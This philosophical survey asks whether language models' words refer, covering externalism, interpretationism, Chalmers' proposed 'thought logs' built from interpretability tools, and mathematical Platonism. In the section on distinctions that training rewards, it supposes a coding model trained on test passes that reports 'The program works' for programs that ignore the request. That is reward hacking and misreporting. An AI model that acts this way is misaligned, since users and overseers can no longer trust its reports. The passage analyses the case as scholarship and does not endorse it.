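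### Whether a history singles out one thing

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen in *Computational Linguistics*, Ostertag objects that a word's history doesn't in general explain what it refers to. He relies on a theory that explaining why something happened requires explaining why it happened rather than something else. His example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. Untreated syphilis explains why John has paresis rather than José, who never had syphilis, but it wouldn't explain why John has it rather than another untreated patient.

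History can explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ, since XYZ had no part in how people on Earth came to use the word. But it can't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen, because every water molecule contains an oxygen atom, so every encounter with water has also been an encounter with oxygen. Quine's linguist had the same problem, since every encounter with a rabbit is also an encounter with undetached rabbit parts.

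Externalists could appeal to experts, since chemists apply "water" to pure H2O and don't apply it to pure oxygen. Ostertag replies that chemists' usage varies with their purposes. A chemist who asks for more warm water to heat a reaction will accept any normal mixture of isotopes, but the same request could mean something narrower in an isotope-sensitive experiment. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to the right uses, which seems to require the beliefs and abilities that the simple theory was meant to make unnecessary.

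The best reply is that a word's history includes much more than contact with a substance. People ask for water to drink, and they don't call the gas in an oxygen cylinder "water". The people who wrote the training text already had whatever singles out the liquid for human speakers, and the model only needs to inherit the result. Quine would not have granted that anything singles it out even for them. But if human words do refer determinately, Ostertag's objection counts only against the claim that history is enough by itself. He accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models could have the right intentions, or if reference didn't require deferring to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

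### Whether a model needs intentions

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a speaker's intentions are indispensable to meaning. In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying kind of bat and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false, although it would be true on the meaning her listeners naturally give it. If so, her intention helped determine what "bat" meant.

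They then extend the point to all words. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, so something has to tie a particular use to one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English, and they think the speaker's intention is needed to settle which she is speaking. The intention can be implicit, so she needn't reflect on it. By "implicit" they mean, roughly, that her internal representation of what she wants to say leads her to say it.

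They deny that models have even implicit intentions. Training teaches a model to predict tokens, many of which don't correspond to units of meaning. The same kind of network can also process protein structures or brain scans, and they see nothing in a model's vectors that marks those vectors as standing for language. Against Mandelkern and Linzen, they cite Kripke's example of someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon". On Kripke's account, a speaker who doesn't intend to use a name as earlier speakers did hasn't borrowed their reference.

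Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning the word has in a sentence, but this is true only of the vector the model starts with, before its layers add context. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that whether "kiwi" stands for the bird or the fruit in a model's output needn't depend on an intention. They cite work by Coenen and colleagues on an earlier language model, BERT, whose vectors for an ambiguous word fell into separate clusters for its different senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still reply that separating two senses is not the same as meaning one of them.

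If an implicit intention is defined as a representation that leads to an output, researchers could use probes and steering to look for evidence of one. They would then have to show that the state they found represents water and not just the word "water", which again requires a theory of what fixes meaning.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, "The sample contains water" is neither true nor false when a model writes it. They accept that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from such sentences. A laboratory could rely on the sentence as it relies on the colour of a test strip, if past samples had usually contained water when the model wrote it.

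### Grammar and design as sources of meaning

The philosopher Mitchell Green agrees with Koch that models' words refer but rejects his argument. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green disputes Koch's claim that models are built to apply words "in just the same way" as their training text. Models build vectors from statistics about words, and it isn't established that people learn language this way. People can also look at a beach ball and call it red, which a model without perception can't do. Koch's best reply is that his argument requires only that the words have the same reference, and people can refer to the same thing while using a word very differently. A blind person can use "red" to refer to the same colour as a sighted person does.

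Green prefers to start from J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, in which someone utters words as words of a language, in keeping with its grammar. A person who knows no Swahili can utter "Mbwa anabweka", treating the first word as a noun and the second as a verb. She doesn't understand the sentence, but it still means that the dog barks. Since language models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words carry their usual meaning. Unlike Koch's argument, Green's covers words such as "all" and "must", which nobody introduced by pointing at a sample. But the English of Earth and that of Twin Earth have the same grammar, so grammar alone can't explain why a model's "water" refers to H2O. To explain that, Green would probably have to mention where the model's training text came from, as the externalists do.

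Another proposal is that a model's words refer only derivatively, through the intentions of its designers. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, a task that doesn't depend on what the books mean. On this view, a model learns the probabilities of word sequences without joining any chain of communication. Its sentences can still be true or false because people designed it to produce true answers. A thermostat that shows the correct temperature displays a truth, though it intends nothing. An automated email from a bank can refer to a customer called Samuel even if no employee had him in mind.

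The paper supports its account of training partly with ChatGPT's description of itself, which adds little because ChatGPT attributed it to public documents. The comparison of pre-training with counting is also doubtful, because a count discards almost everything about how the writers used "and", while pre-training retains much of it. The designers' intentions are too general to settle what "elm" refers to. They wanted the model to answer in English, where the word's reference depends on other English speakers.

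### How reference can shift

In "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973), Gareth Evans pointed out that a name can change its reference without anyone intending it to. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood and applied the name to the island. He intended to use it as others did, so on Kripke's picture it should still refer to the mainland, yet it now refers to the island. Kripke answered that speakers' later intention to talk about the island had overridden the original intention to use the name as others did. Evans concluded that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. Most of what people believe about "Madagascar", true or false, derives from the island.

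Koch adapts this theory to models by treating statistics about the words surrounding a name as the associated information. He concedes that developers could train an AI system to depart from human usage, but thinks that pre-training on human text prevents this in language models. It isn't clear that pre-training still prevents it after the reinforcement learning that follows.

For example, a laboratory might reward its model for writing "water" whenever a sensor gives a certain reading. If a clear solvent gives the same reading, the model will learn to write "water" for both liquids. On Koch's version of Kripke's picture, the word still refers to water because the model has formed no intention to use it differently, so its reports that the solvent is water are false. On Evans's theory, the word's reference depends on whether human text or the sensor is now the dominant source of the information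 associated with it. If the sensor is, "water" might come to refer to whatever produces the reading, and the same reports would be true. Koch leaves open the details needed to decide this. On either theory, a chemist who reads "water" as ordinary English will sometimes mistake solvent for water.

A community can also change a word's meaning. Green's example is "beg the question", which used to mean only assuming a premise that is in dispute. So many people used it to mean "raise the question" that it now means that as well. One speaker can't change English this way, so a single model that drifts from normal usage is making mistakes by the standards of English. Researchers have observed changes in models' vocabulary during training, so developers can't assume that a word keeps the use it had in human text.

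### Shared words in practice

Anthropic relies on shared reference when it tells its model, Claude, how to behave. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and conduct it wants from Claude and is used in training, Anthropic says that it uses ethical words in their ordinary sense. For example, it explains "good values" as genuine care and ethical motivation together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than as a fixed set of correct values. This explanation will guide Claude as intended only if Claude uses "care" and "wisdom" as people do. Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because of the role human text plays in its training.

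Externalism supports this expectation better for "water" than for "good". Samples of water share a composition that chemists could discover. The actions people call good may have nothing comparable in common, and there are no experts on goodness to whom everyone defers. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, who wrote most of the constitution, acknowledges that people disagree about ethics but sees "a kind of shared ethics across people and cultures", such as a dislike of being manipulated. If she is right, the ordinary sense of "good" may be clear enough in such cases. Where people disagree about what is good, a model that uses the word as they do will inherit the disagreement. Even a model that means what people mean by "harm" might misjudge which actions are harmful, or do harm despite judging correctly.

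### What developers could check

If externalism is right, "water" can have a determinate reference in a model's output, and developers could check that reference without looking inside the model. They would check where the training text came from and whether later training had changed how the model uses the word. If the model learned "water" from ordinary human writing and still uses it the same way, the word refers to water.

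The model's beliefs about water may still be wrong, just as Luke is wrong about Peano. A model that writes "Water boils at 50°C at sea level" has made a mistake about water, which anyone can show with a kettle and a thermometer. The model may also be bad at recognising water, just as many people are bad at recognising elms. A laboratory therefore has to test the model's reports, but it knows which substance to test for.

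Externalism gives developers less help with "I was uncertain". English speakers learned to apply "uncertain" to a state they found in themselves and one another long before language models existed. If a model inherits the word, the word refers to that state, but this doesn't settle whether the model is ever in it. Chemists can test whether a new liquid is water by comparing its composition with that of known samples, but it isn't clear what developers should compare to test for uncertainty. The state might be a kind of brain activity, which a model lacks, or a feeling, which nobody knows how to detect in a model. It might also be a role in guiding behaviour, such as making someone hesitate or check an answer, which a model could have. In people these normally occur together, so past use of the word gives little guidance about whether it applies to a system that has only one of them.

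Deference to experts doesn't help much either. Someone who can't identify an elm can rely on a botanist, but there are no established experts on when a model is uncertain. Developers could decide that "uncertain" in a model's reports stands for a near-even split in probability between two answers, and train the model to use it that way. They would then know what the word stood for, but only because they had given it a new use, as in Kripke's example of naming a pet aardvark "Napoleon". Users who read "I was uncertain" as ordinary English could still misunderstand it.

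## The case that meaning is what the best interpretation assigns

Interpretationists hold that a system believes, wants and means whatever the best overall interpretation of its words and behavior assigns to it. If a model writes "I was uncertain", they would ask whether it also hedges, checks its work and gives up its answer easily when someone objects. If the ordinary meaning of "uncertain" makes the best sense of all this, they would say the model's word has that meaning, and that there is no deeper fact about what it means.

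### Solving for belief and meaning together

The American philosopher Donald Davidson developed this approach in the early 1970s from Quine's story of the field linguist. His interpreter can observe which sentences a speaker accepts as true and what is happening around her at the time. But whether she accepts a sentence depends on both what it means in her language and what she believes. The interpreter could work out either her meanings or her beliefs if he knew the other, but he starts out knowing neither. His problem is like solving x + y = 10, where any value of x will do if y makes up the difference.

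Davidson's answer was the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about what is in front of her. Holding her beliefs roughly fixed, the interpreter can then work out what her words mean. Davidson thought interpreters had to assume this, because if most of a speaker's beliefs seemed false, nothing would show what those beliefs were about.

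Suppose Karl, whose language nobody else knows, looks through a window at a white field and says "Blim". A film crew has covered the field with plastic snow. He might mean that there is snow and be mistaken, or mean that the ground is white and be right. Then he walks outside, picks up a handful of plastic and takes back what he said.

| What Karl does | If "Blim" means "There is snow" | If "Blim" means "The ground is white" |
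|---|---|---|
| Says "Blim" at the window | He wrongly believes there is snow | He rightly believes the ground is white |
| Takes it back outside | He now rightly believes there is no snow | He now believes the ground isn't white, while standing on it |

At the window, a crude version of charity favours "The ground is white", because that makes Karl right. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) argued for a better version, which attributes to Karl the mistakes we would have made with his evidence and training. Anyone at that window would have thought there was snow, so Karl's mistake is no reason to reject "There is snow". Once Karl is outside, "The ground is white" attributes to him a mistake that nobody in his position would make.

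Lewis's version requires that a single way of learning would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. This also suits language models. If a model's training text ends before an election, it may name the previous president as the current one. Under crude charity, an interpreter could reinterpret "president" to make the model right. Under Lewis's version, the interpreter would attribute to the model the same false belief that a person who had read nothing since the election would have.

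### Lewis's other constraints

Lewis's interpreter, who knows every physical fact about Karl, was a way of dramatising the question of how those facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means. They include his history and what he would do in other circumstances. Besides charity, Lewis listed five constraints on a correct interpretation:

- Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.
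- They should include those that people need to share a language. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want to say it only when there is one, and should expect the same of others.
- A finite and fairly simple set of rules should generate the meanings of his sentences.
- The sentences he is disposed to utter should normally express his beliefs, unless he has a reason to deceive.
- His beliefs and desires should be the same whether he expresses them in his language or we express them in ours.

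Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour first, and his language afterwards. He thought Davidson's method relied too heavily on speech. Lewis's approach is hard to apply to a chatbot, which does little except produce text. A model that can operate a computer gives an interpreter more behaviour to examine. If it writes that a file is safe to delete but makes a backup first, the backup is evidence about what it believes or what it means by "safe".

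In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later said that the interpreter should look for the scheme that best fits Karl's whole kind. His example was the Texas Instruments 58C, a mass-produced calculator. A hardware state counts as storing a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does in 58Cs generally. A defective 58C in the same state also stores that number, even if the state has different effects there. This gives engineers a standard for calling one machine faulty, although Kripke's sceptic could still ask what function the whole product line computes.

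A language model's kind is less clear. A company may train one model and adjust its weights for several products, and customers may adjust them again. Suppose one adjusted copy applies "water" to another solvent. The copy is making mistakes if its kind is the whole family of models, but if its kind includes only systems with the same weights, the word may mean something else in its output. Lewis accepted that meaning is indeterminate to the extent that different choices of kind give conflicting results.

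### Why fitting the behaviour isn't enough

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argued that an interpretation could fit all of a subject's behaviour and still be absurd. Suppose a subject, Karl, has the same experiences and does the same things in two possible worlds. In the ordinary world, the things he never sees are much like the things he sees, while in the nasty world they are all horrible.

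A sensible interpretation might be that, if Karl acts in a certain way, he gives the ordinary world a probability of 0.9 and a value of 10, and the nasty world a probability of 0.1 and a value of −20. The expected value of the action is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. Swapping both pairs of numbers between the worlds gives a second interpretation, in which Karl is almost certain that everything out of sight is horrible and wants it to be. The expected value is still 7. Since nothing else about the worlds affects his choice, both interpretations explain his behaviour equally well.

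Looking inside Karl's head wouldn't necessarily help, because Lewis's argument covers the causal roles of inner states as well as outward behaviour. He admitted that his proof relied on drastic simplifications, such as leaving out changes in basic values, and he only conjectured that a more realistic version would give the same result. If he was right, developers can't exclude every perverse reading of a model just by tracing the causes and effects of its activations.

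### Natural and unnatural referents

Lewis concluded that something must also constrain what thoughts and words can be about. Some classes contain things that are really alike, and others are arbitrary collections. The philosopher Nelson Goodman, for example, invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Grue things have less in common than green things do. Lewis thought green things were in turn a less natural class than metal things, and metal things a less natural class than silver things.

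The most natural properties, in his view, are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects them to these. The best interpretation balances fitting the subject's behaviour against choosing natural referents, so it will sometimes assign an unnatural referent because it fits the behaviour better, as when it interprets "grue" to mean grue.

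This gives Lewis an answer to Putnam's permutation argument. The reading on which "cat" often applies to cherries preserves the truth value of "A cat is on a mat", but the ordinary reading does this too and has a far more natural referent. Lewis answered Kripke's sceptic in the same way. Quus is "worse by a disjunction" than plus, because its definition needs a separate clause for large numbers. If nothing about a speaker favours either meaning, she means plus by default. To mean quus, she would have to say or think something that fits plus badly.

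Williams (2007) considers this appeal to naturalness the best response an interpretationist can give to the inscrutability of reference. It works less well against Quine's examples. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis conceded that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only slightly less natural than rabbits, if at all. He was content to leave some indeterminacy of this sort, and had already granted in 1974 that the meanings of whole sentences don't settle the meanings of their parts. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still differ on a subject's beliefs, desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. If anyone proved that they could, Lewis would conclude that some constraint was still missing.

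The theory also depends on the claim that classes are real features of the world, and that some are natural and others arbitrary. Van Fraassen calls this claim "anti-nominalism". Lewis thought a nominalist might be able to accept the constraint too, by treating objective resemblance between things as a basic fact.

### "Just more theory"

Putnam objected that anyone who proposes a constraint on reference only adds more sentences to the total theory. If Lewis adds "Words refer to natural classes", Putnam can reinterpret this sentence along with the rest, so that "natural" applies to exactly the classes that his permuted reading uses. The new sentence is then true on the permuted reading too, so the constraint has excluded nothing.

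Lewis replied that the constraint requires words to have natural referents, not merely that a sentence saying they do come out true. A permuted reading can make "Words refer to natural classes" true by changing what "natural" means, but it still assigns unnatural referents and so violates the constraint. Similarly, reinterpreting a sign that gives a bridge's limit as three tonnes doesn't change how much the bridge can carry.

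Lewis admitted that the sceptic can't lose the debate, since she can always ask what the words of the latest answer refer to. But the answer may still be correct, and its words may refer determinately because of the constraint it describes. Lewis held that speakers don't decide how their words refer. He thought Putnam's objection was tempting because people suppose they do, and they would have to state any such decision in words that were themselves open to reinterpretation.

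This is a good defence against the objection, but it doesn't show that naturalness fixes reference. Lewis's main reason for thinking that something must fix it was that human words obviously have fairly determinate reference. We can't assume the same of a language model's words when the question is whether they refer. A defender of Lewis could say that naturalness belongs to the things referred to, so if it narrows down what people mean, it should do the same for any system that has beliefs and goals.

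### Distinctions that training rewards

A model's training may reward distinctions that people don't normally make. On Lewis's theory, this doesn't change which properties are natural, because naturalness doesn't depend on anyone's interests. It can still change which interpretation is best, because it can change the behaviour that the interpretation has to fit. The classifier that attached "wolf" to snow is an easy case. Wolves and snow are both fairly natural kinds, so the choice between them depends mostly on the classifier's responses, which fit snow better.

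Suppose instead that developers reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, and it learns to write "The program works". That sentence could mean that the program does what the user asked or that it passes the tests. Nobody knows how to count the definitions that connect either property to physics, so we can't use naturalness to choose between these meanings. If the model writes "The program works" about programs that pass the tests but plainly ignore the request, its behaviour fits "passes the tests" better. But an interpreter could also say that "works" has its ordinary meaning and that the model is mistaken or lying.

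The principle of charity would normally help to decide which interpretation is best. But Lewis noted that training can change a person's basic values and way of learning, and said charity should apply less strictly where it has. Reinforcement learning may change a model in both respects, and developers don't know by how much.

Another option is to count a property as natural for a network if the network can compute it easily. Lewis rejected any theory that defines natural properties as the ones people happen to think about, because an interpreter needs to know which properties are natural before working out what anyone is thinking about. A measure of how easily a network computes a property avoids this circularity, and developers could apply it. But a property with no English name might be more natural for the model than being water. The best interpretation might then assign the model's word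 "water" a property its users had never heard of.

### From Karl to a thought log

Chalmers proposes turning Lewis's thought experiment into a research programme, which he calls propositional interpretability. It aims to find a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be, or giving it a 50 per cent probability. Chalmers argues that a list of active concepts isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a model that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because a model that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war.

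Davidson's interpreter worked only from behaviour, while Lewis's had all the physical facts. Chalmers would give the interpreter the computational facts (the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history) and relevant facts about its surroundings. The aim is to produce a thought log, a running record of the system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

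This doesn't require a model to have a mind. Chalmers allows for generalised attitudes, which even a thermostat can have, since it represents the current temperature and aims at another. He also accommodates Putnam's point that the reference of "water" depends on the speaker's surroundings. If the interpreter lacks the facts about those surroundings, the log can use the description "the clear liquid around here". That would often be enough to predict what a system will do, but a laboratory that needed to know whether its samples were H2O would still have to find out what the liquid was.

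### A cow, or a horse in the dark

To produce a thought log, researchers need a theory of what makes an inner state represent one thing rather than another. Philosophers call such theories psychosemantics. Many appeal to information (what a state correlates with) or use (what it causes). Nobody has a complete theory yet. Chalmers says it isn't obvious whether one is possible, but he thinks partial theories, limited to certain systems or attitudes, probably are.

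A puzzle that Jerry Fodor made famous shows why correlation isn't enough to determine what a state represents. Suppose an animal detector has a state that occurs whenever a cow is present, and also whenever a horse is present in the dark. It seems that the state represents cows and the detector makes mistakes at night. But the state correlates better with "cow or horse in the dark" than with "cow". If it represents whatever it correlates with best, it represents "cow or horse in the dark", and the detector is never wrong.

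One reply is that only the conditions in which the system learned or evolved count toward what a state means. If all the training pictures showed animals in daylight, the state correlated with cows during training, and its response to horses at night is a mistake. But it also correlated with "cow or horse in the dark", since both descriptions fit the same daylight pictures. If the training set included horses at night labelled "cow", the reply gives the wrong answer. The way the system uses the state may help. If the state leads a farm robot to fetch milking equipment, that makes sense for cows but not for horses. Lewis could add that cows form a more natural class than a mixture of cows and badly lit horses.

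Researchers face a similar problem with real models. They use sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. In 2024, researchers applied one with 34 million units to Claude 3 Sonnet. About 100 units were active at a time, and just under half of all the units seemed to have an interpretable meaning. One responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, but Chalmers notes that other bridges could activate it too. The unit might represent the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes activate by mistake, or it might represent a wider class of bridges. When the researchers amplified it, Claude talked obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge, and this evidence from how the model uses the unit favours the narrower reading.

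### What current methods could log

Chalmers finds that none of the current methods comes close to a thought log. Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for, but they mostly find concepts and don't show how a model combines "Australia" and "hot" into the proposition that Australia is hot. Some of their units may not correspond to concepts at all. A unit that is active when a model flatters its user doesn't show that the model has a concept of flattery, since people can flatter without having one. Similarly, a unit that is active when a model is uncertain wouldn't show that the model has a concept of uncertainty for its word "uncertain" to express.

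Probes can detect whole propositions. Chalmers describes one by Feng and colleagues that recovers facts such as "Greg lives in Italy". It first finds the names and countries in the activations, then identifies which ones the model has bound together. To train a probe, though, researchers have to know whether the proposition is true in each training example. That is easy for an Othello board or a small invented world, but much harder for ordinary conversation. It also isn't clear how to extend probes from beliefs to goals.

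A chain of thought already consists of sentences and may mention goals and probabilities, but it is sometimes inaccurate and is likely to leave out important attitudes. If a system doesn't use a chain of thought to reach its answers, there is little reason to expect one produced for the log to reflect what the system does.

Chalmers also discusses causal tracing, a method that looks for the activations a model needs to complete a sentence correctly. Kevin Meng and colleagues used it to find where a model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then altered the model so that it placed the tower in Rome. The altered model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called". The log entry "the model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would fit the travel advice but not the failed completion,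 and no other simple belief fits both.

### Whether there is one log to recover

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that there may be no single correct log of an AI system's beliefs and desires. Several incompatible sets could satisfy every constraint equally well, even if the interpreter assumes ideal rationality. A log would then partly reflect the choices of the people who built the logging system. The paper concludes that researchers must either give up interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to single out one set of attitudes.

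Davidson didn't think indeterminacy was so serious. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which use different numbers to record the same temperatures. The comparison works if one interpretation can be converted into another without losing anything, but not if a model wants its users to be well under one interpretation and wants them to suffer under another.

Lewis would probably look for a missing constraint, which is how he found naturalness. If several interpretations still tied for best, he suggested counting only what they have in common. A developer could likewise log only the attitudes that all the best interpretations share. The log would be shorter but wouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice. But if the interpretations differed even on the model's goals, the log would omit what the developer most wanted to know.

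Stricter rationality constraints could instead rule out every interpretation. Chalmers points out that on many questions a language model's verdict depends on how people word the prompt. He suggests treating these as cases of in-between belief, where the model has no definite view. No interpretation of such a model would satisfy a constraint that required stable and fully consistent beliefs. Relaxing the constraint until some interpretation satisfies it could allow several. Strict constraints are therefore more promising for narrow systems such as chess programs than for models that converse on any topic.

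### What a log leaves out

Another complaint is that a log of attitudes leaves out differences in mechanism that matter. Suppose two networks both answer yes to the question "Is the capital of France either Paris or Lyon?" One looks up the stored fact that Paris is the capital and then applies a general routine for "or". The other has memorised the answer to this exact question. The log would show the same belief for both. But if a developer changes the stored capital from Paris to Marseille, the first network will answer no and the second will still answer yes.

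The problem is widespread because anyone who believes one proposition arguably also believes every "or" statement that contains it, so the full list of beliefs is infinite. Chalmers suggests logging only attitudes that are active at the time. This makes the list manageable but doesn't distinguish the two networks, because both actively judge that the capital is Paris or Lyon when they answer. His idea of mechanism logging would distinguish them by recording which internal process produced each attitude.

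Developers may still have reason to describe a system's attitudes once they know its mechanisms. Chalmers agrees that an account of the algorithm will often predict behaviour better, but he argues that it may be too complicated for people to follow, doesn't give the system's reasons for acting, and misses what differently built systems have in common. For example, two chess programs may share no circuits but both be trying to win.

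## Platonist and nominalist accounts of words for abstract things

A detector can respond to cows because cows are in some places and not in others. The number 91 has no location or physical effects, so no state of a brain or a device could correlate with its presence. Kripke's account has a similar problem because it traces a name through a chain of speakers back to an initial naming, and nobody ever pointed at 91 and gave it a name. Yet "91 is not prime" seems as plainly true as anything people say about cows.

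Platonists take the sentence "91 is not prime" to be about a number. Nominalists deny that there are numbers, so they need another explanation of why it is right to say this and wrong to say "91 is prime".

### The case for Platonism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2009) divides mathematical platonism into three claims: there are mathematical objects, they are abstract, and they don't depend on people or their language. An abstract object is not located in space or time and causes nothing. Platonism takes its name from Plato's theory of eternal Forms, but philosophers now debate it mostly without reference to Plato's own views.

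The best-known argument for platonism comes from Frege. Its premises are that mathematical sentences work like other sentences and that most accepted theorems are true. "Eleven is prime" seems to have the same structure as "Evelyn is prim", an example from John Burgess. "Evelyn is prim" can't be true unless there is somebody called Evelyn. If "Eleven is prime" works in the same way, it can't be true unless the number eleven exists.

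In *Mathematical Truth*, Benacerraf (1973) compares "There are at least three large cities older than New York" with "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17". (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14.) On the face of it, cities make the first sentence true, and numbers, such as 28, 496 and 8,128, make the second true. This reading also explains why people can reason with both kinds of sentence together. If a jury has 12 members and 12 is divisible by 4, a judge can split the jury into four equal groups. Anyone who thinks "12" works differently in the two premises has to explain why the conclusion follows.

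Another argument for Platonism, due to Quine and Putnam, is that science can't do without mathematics. In Mark Colyvan's version, we ought to believe in exactly those things that are indispensable to our best theories, and mathematical objects are among them. Newton's law of gravitation, for instance, multiplies two masses and divides by the square of a distance, and these are operations on numbers. Someone who believes in electrons because they're indispensable to physics seems to have the same reason to believe in numbers. It's less clear why facts about objects outside space and time should help anyone predict the path of a planet, but Platonists can at least describe what physicists do with mathematics without rewriting it.

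### Benacerraf's dilemma

Benacerraf thought that reading mathematics at face value made mathematical knowledge mysterious, because he assumed that knowing something requires a causal connection with what makes it true. In his example, Hermione knows that the black thing in her hand is a truffle partly because its being a truffle helps to cause her belief. Similarly, we stop believing that someone knows what is in a sealed room if we learn that nothing from the room could have reached him. By this standard, nobody knows anything about numbers. Benacerraf also accepted a causal theory of reference, so he faced the same problem in explaining how "91" could refer to 91.

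An alternative is to start from proof, which is how mathematicians mostly find things out. Perhaps "91 is not prime" is true because people can derive it from accepted axioms. It would then be easy to explain how they know it, since they can check a derivation on paper. Benacerraf called such views "combinatorial" and objected that they don't explain why derivability should amount to truth, when the truth of other sentences depends on what their words refer to. We could label every sentence with an even number of letters "true", but we would learn nothing about truth by doing so. Gödel's incompleteness theorem raises a further difficulty. For any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a computer could list, some arithmetical sentences are neither provable nor refutable. If truth were derivability from those axioms, neither these sentences nor their negations would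 be true.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, Benacerraf presented this as a dilemma for everyone. The American philosopher Hartry Field later turned it into an objection to Platonism that doesn't need a causal theory of knowledge. The mathematical sentences that mathematicians accept are nearly always true. That can hardly be luck, so it should have an explanation, at least in principle. Field argued that it can't have one if the sentences are about objects that are outside space and time and have no causal connection to anything.

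### How Platonists answer

Gödel believed that people have something like a perception of abstract objects, because the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true". Benacerraf agreed that something had to connect mathematicians with their subject matter, but he thought the comparison with perception had little content. Scientists can begin to explain how a truffle affects somebody's eyes and nose, but Gödel offered no comparable explanation of how a set affects anyone.

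In *A Platonist Epistemology*, Balaguer tries to explain how we could have mathematical knowledge without any contact with mathematical objects. He defends "full-blooded" Platonism, on which every mathematical object that could exist does exist. If every possible town existed, a novelist would always describe a real one, however little she travelled. Similarly, a mathematician whose theory is consistent will always describe some objects correctly. But her theory may be true of many different collections of objects, and nothing seems to connect her words with one collection in particular, which makes it harder to say what "91" refers to. Colyvan and Zalta have criticised the view on these grounds.

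Other Platonists think reference requires less. In Frege's example, two lines have the same direction if they are parallel, so anyone who can tell whether lines are parallel can use the phrase "the direction of this line" correctly. On this "lightweight" view, the phrase needs nothing more to refer to a direction. Similarly, the number of forks on a table is the same as the number of knives if they pair off with none left over. "91" then refers to 91 because it makes a definite difference to which sentences are true, and speakers need no other link to the number.

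This is probably the most promising reply to the problem about reference, but it makes numbers less like planets than many Platonists wanted. A direction exists as long as there is a suitable line somewhere, while a planet's existence requires a particular region of space to be a certain way. Critics can reasonably ask whether this is still Platonism or just a Platonist way of describing how people use words.

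### Science without numbers

Nominalists don't have to explain how people reach abstract objects, which is the main attraction of their view, but they must still answer the argument from science. Field tried to answer it directly by showing that physics could be done without numbers.

Field started from David Hilbert's axioms for geometry, which don't mention distances. They say that one point lies between two others, or that the segment from x to y is congruent to (the same length as) the segment from z to w. Hilbert proved that, wherever his axioms hold, mathematicians can assign numbers to pairs of points so that congruent segments get the same number and, if y lies between x and z, the numbers for xy and yz add up to the number for xz. The numbers are then a convenient way to keep track of facts about points. Field did something similar for Newton's theory of gravitation. He compared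 the difference in gravitational potential between two points with the difference between two others, where physicists give the potential at each point as a number.

Field also explained how mathematics could be useful even if numbers don't exist. Suppose there are two cats and three dogs in a room. We can add 2 and 3 to conclude that there are five animals, but we could also reach that conclusion without numbers, by naming the animals and noting that each is different from the rest. Field claimed that mathematics is always like this. He called it conservative, meaning that adding it to a theory of the physical world gives us no new conclusions about that world, only quicker ways of reaching the old ones.

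The most serious objection is that Newtonian gravitation is no longer one of our best theories. David Malament doubted that Field's method would work for quantum mechanics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nominalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2013) still treats this as a major unsolved problem. The same entry raises a difficulty with Field's proof that mathematics is conservative, which uses a theorem of logic that is itself proved using set theory, so a nominalist needs a reason to trust it.

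### Stories and possibilities

Field concluded that "There are infinitely many primes" is false if we take it literally, a view called fictionalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, fictionalists think that "3 is prime" and "The tooth fairy is generous" are untrue for the same reason, which is that "3" and "the tooth fairy" don't refer to anything. They don't claim that mathematicians write a kind of fiction.

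Fictionalists still need to distinguish good arithmetic from bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* gives the example "There are no square prime numbers", which is trivially true if there are no numbers. But "There are no even prime numbers" would then be true as well, and mathematicians reject that because 2 is prime. Field therefore adds the prefix "According to arithmetic", so that "According to arithmetic, 91 is not prime" is true and "According to arithmetic, 91 is prime" is false.

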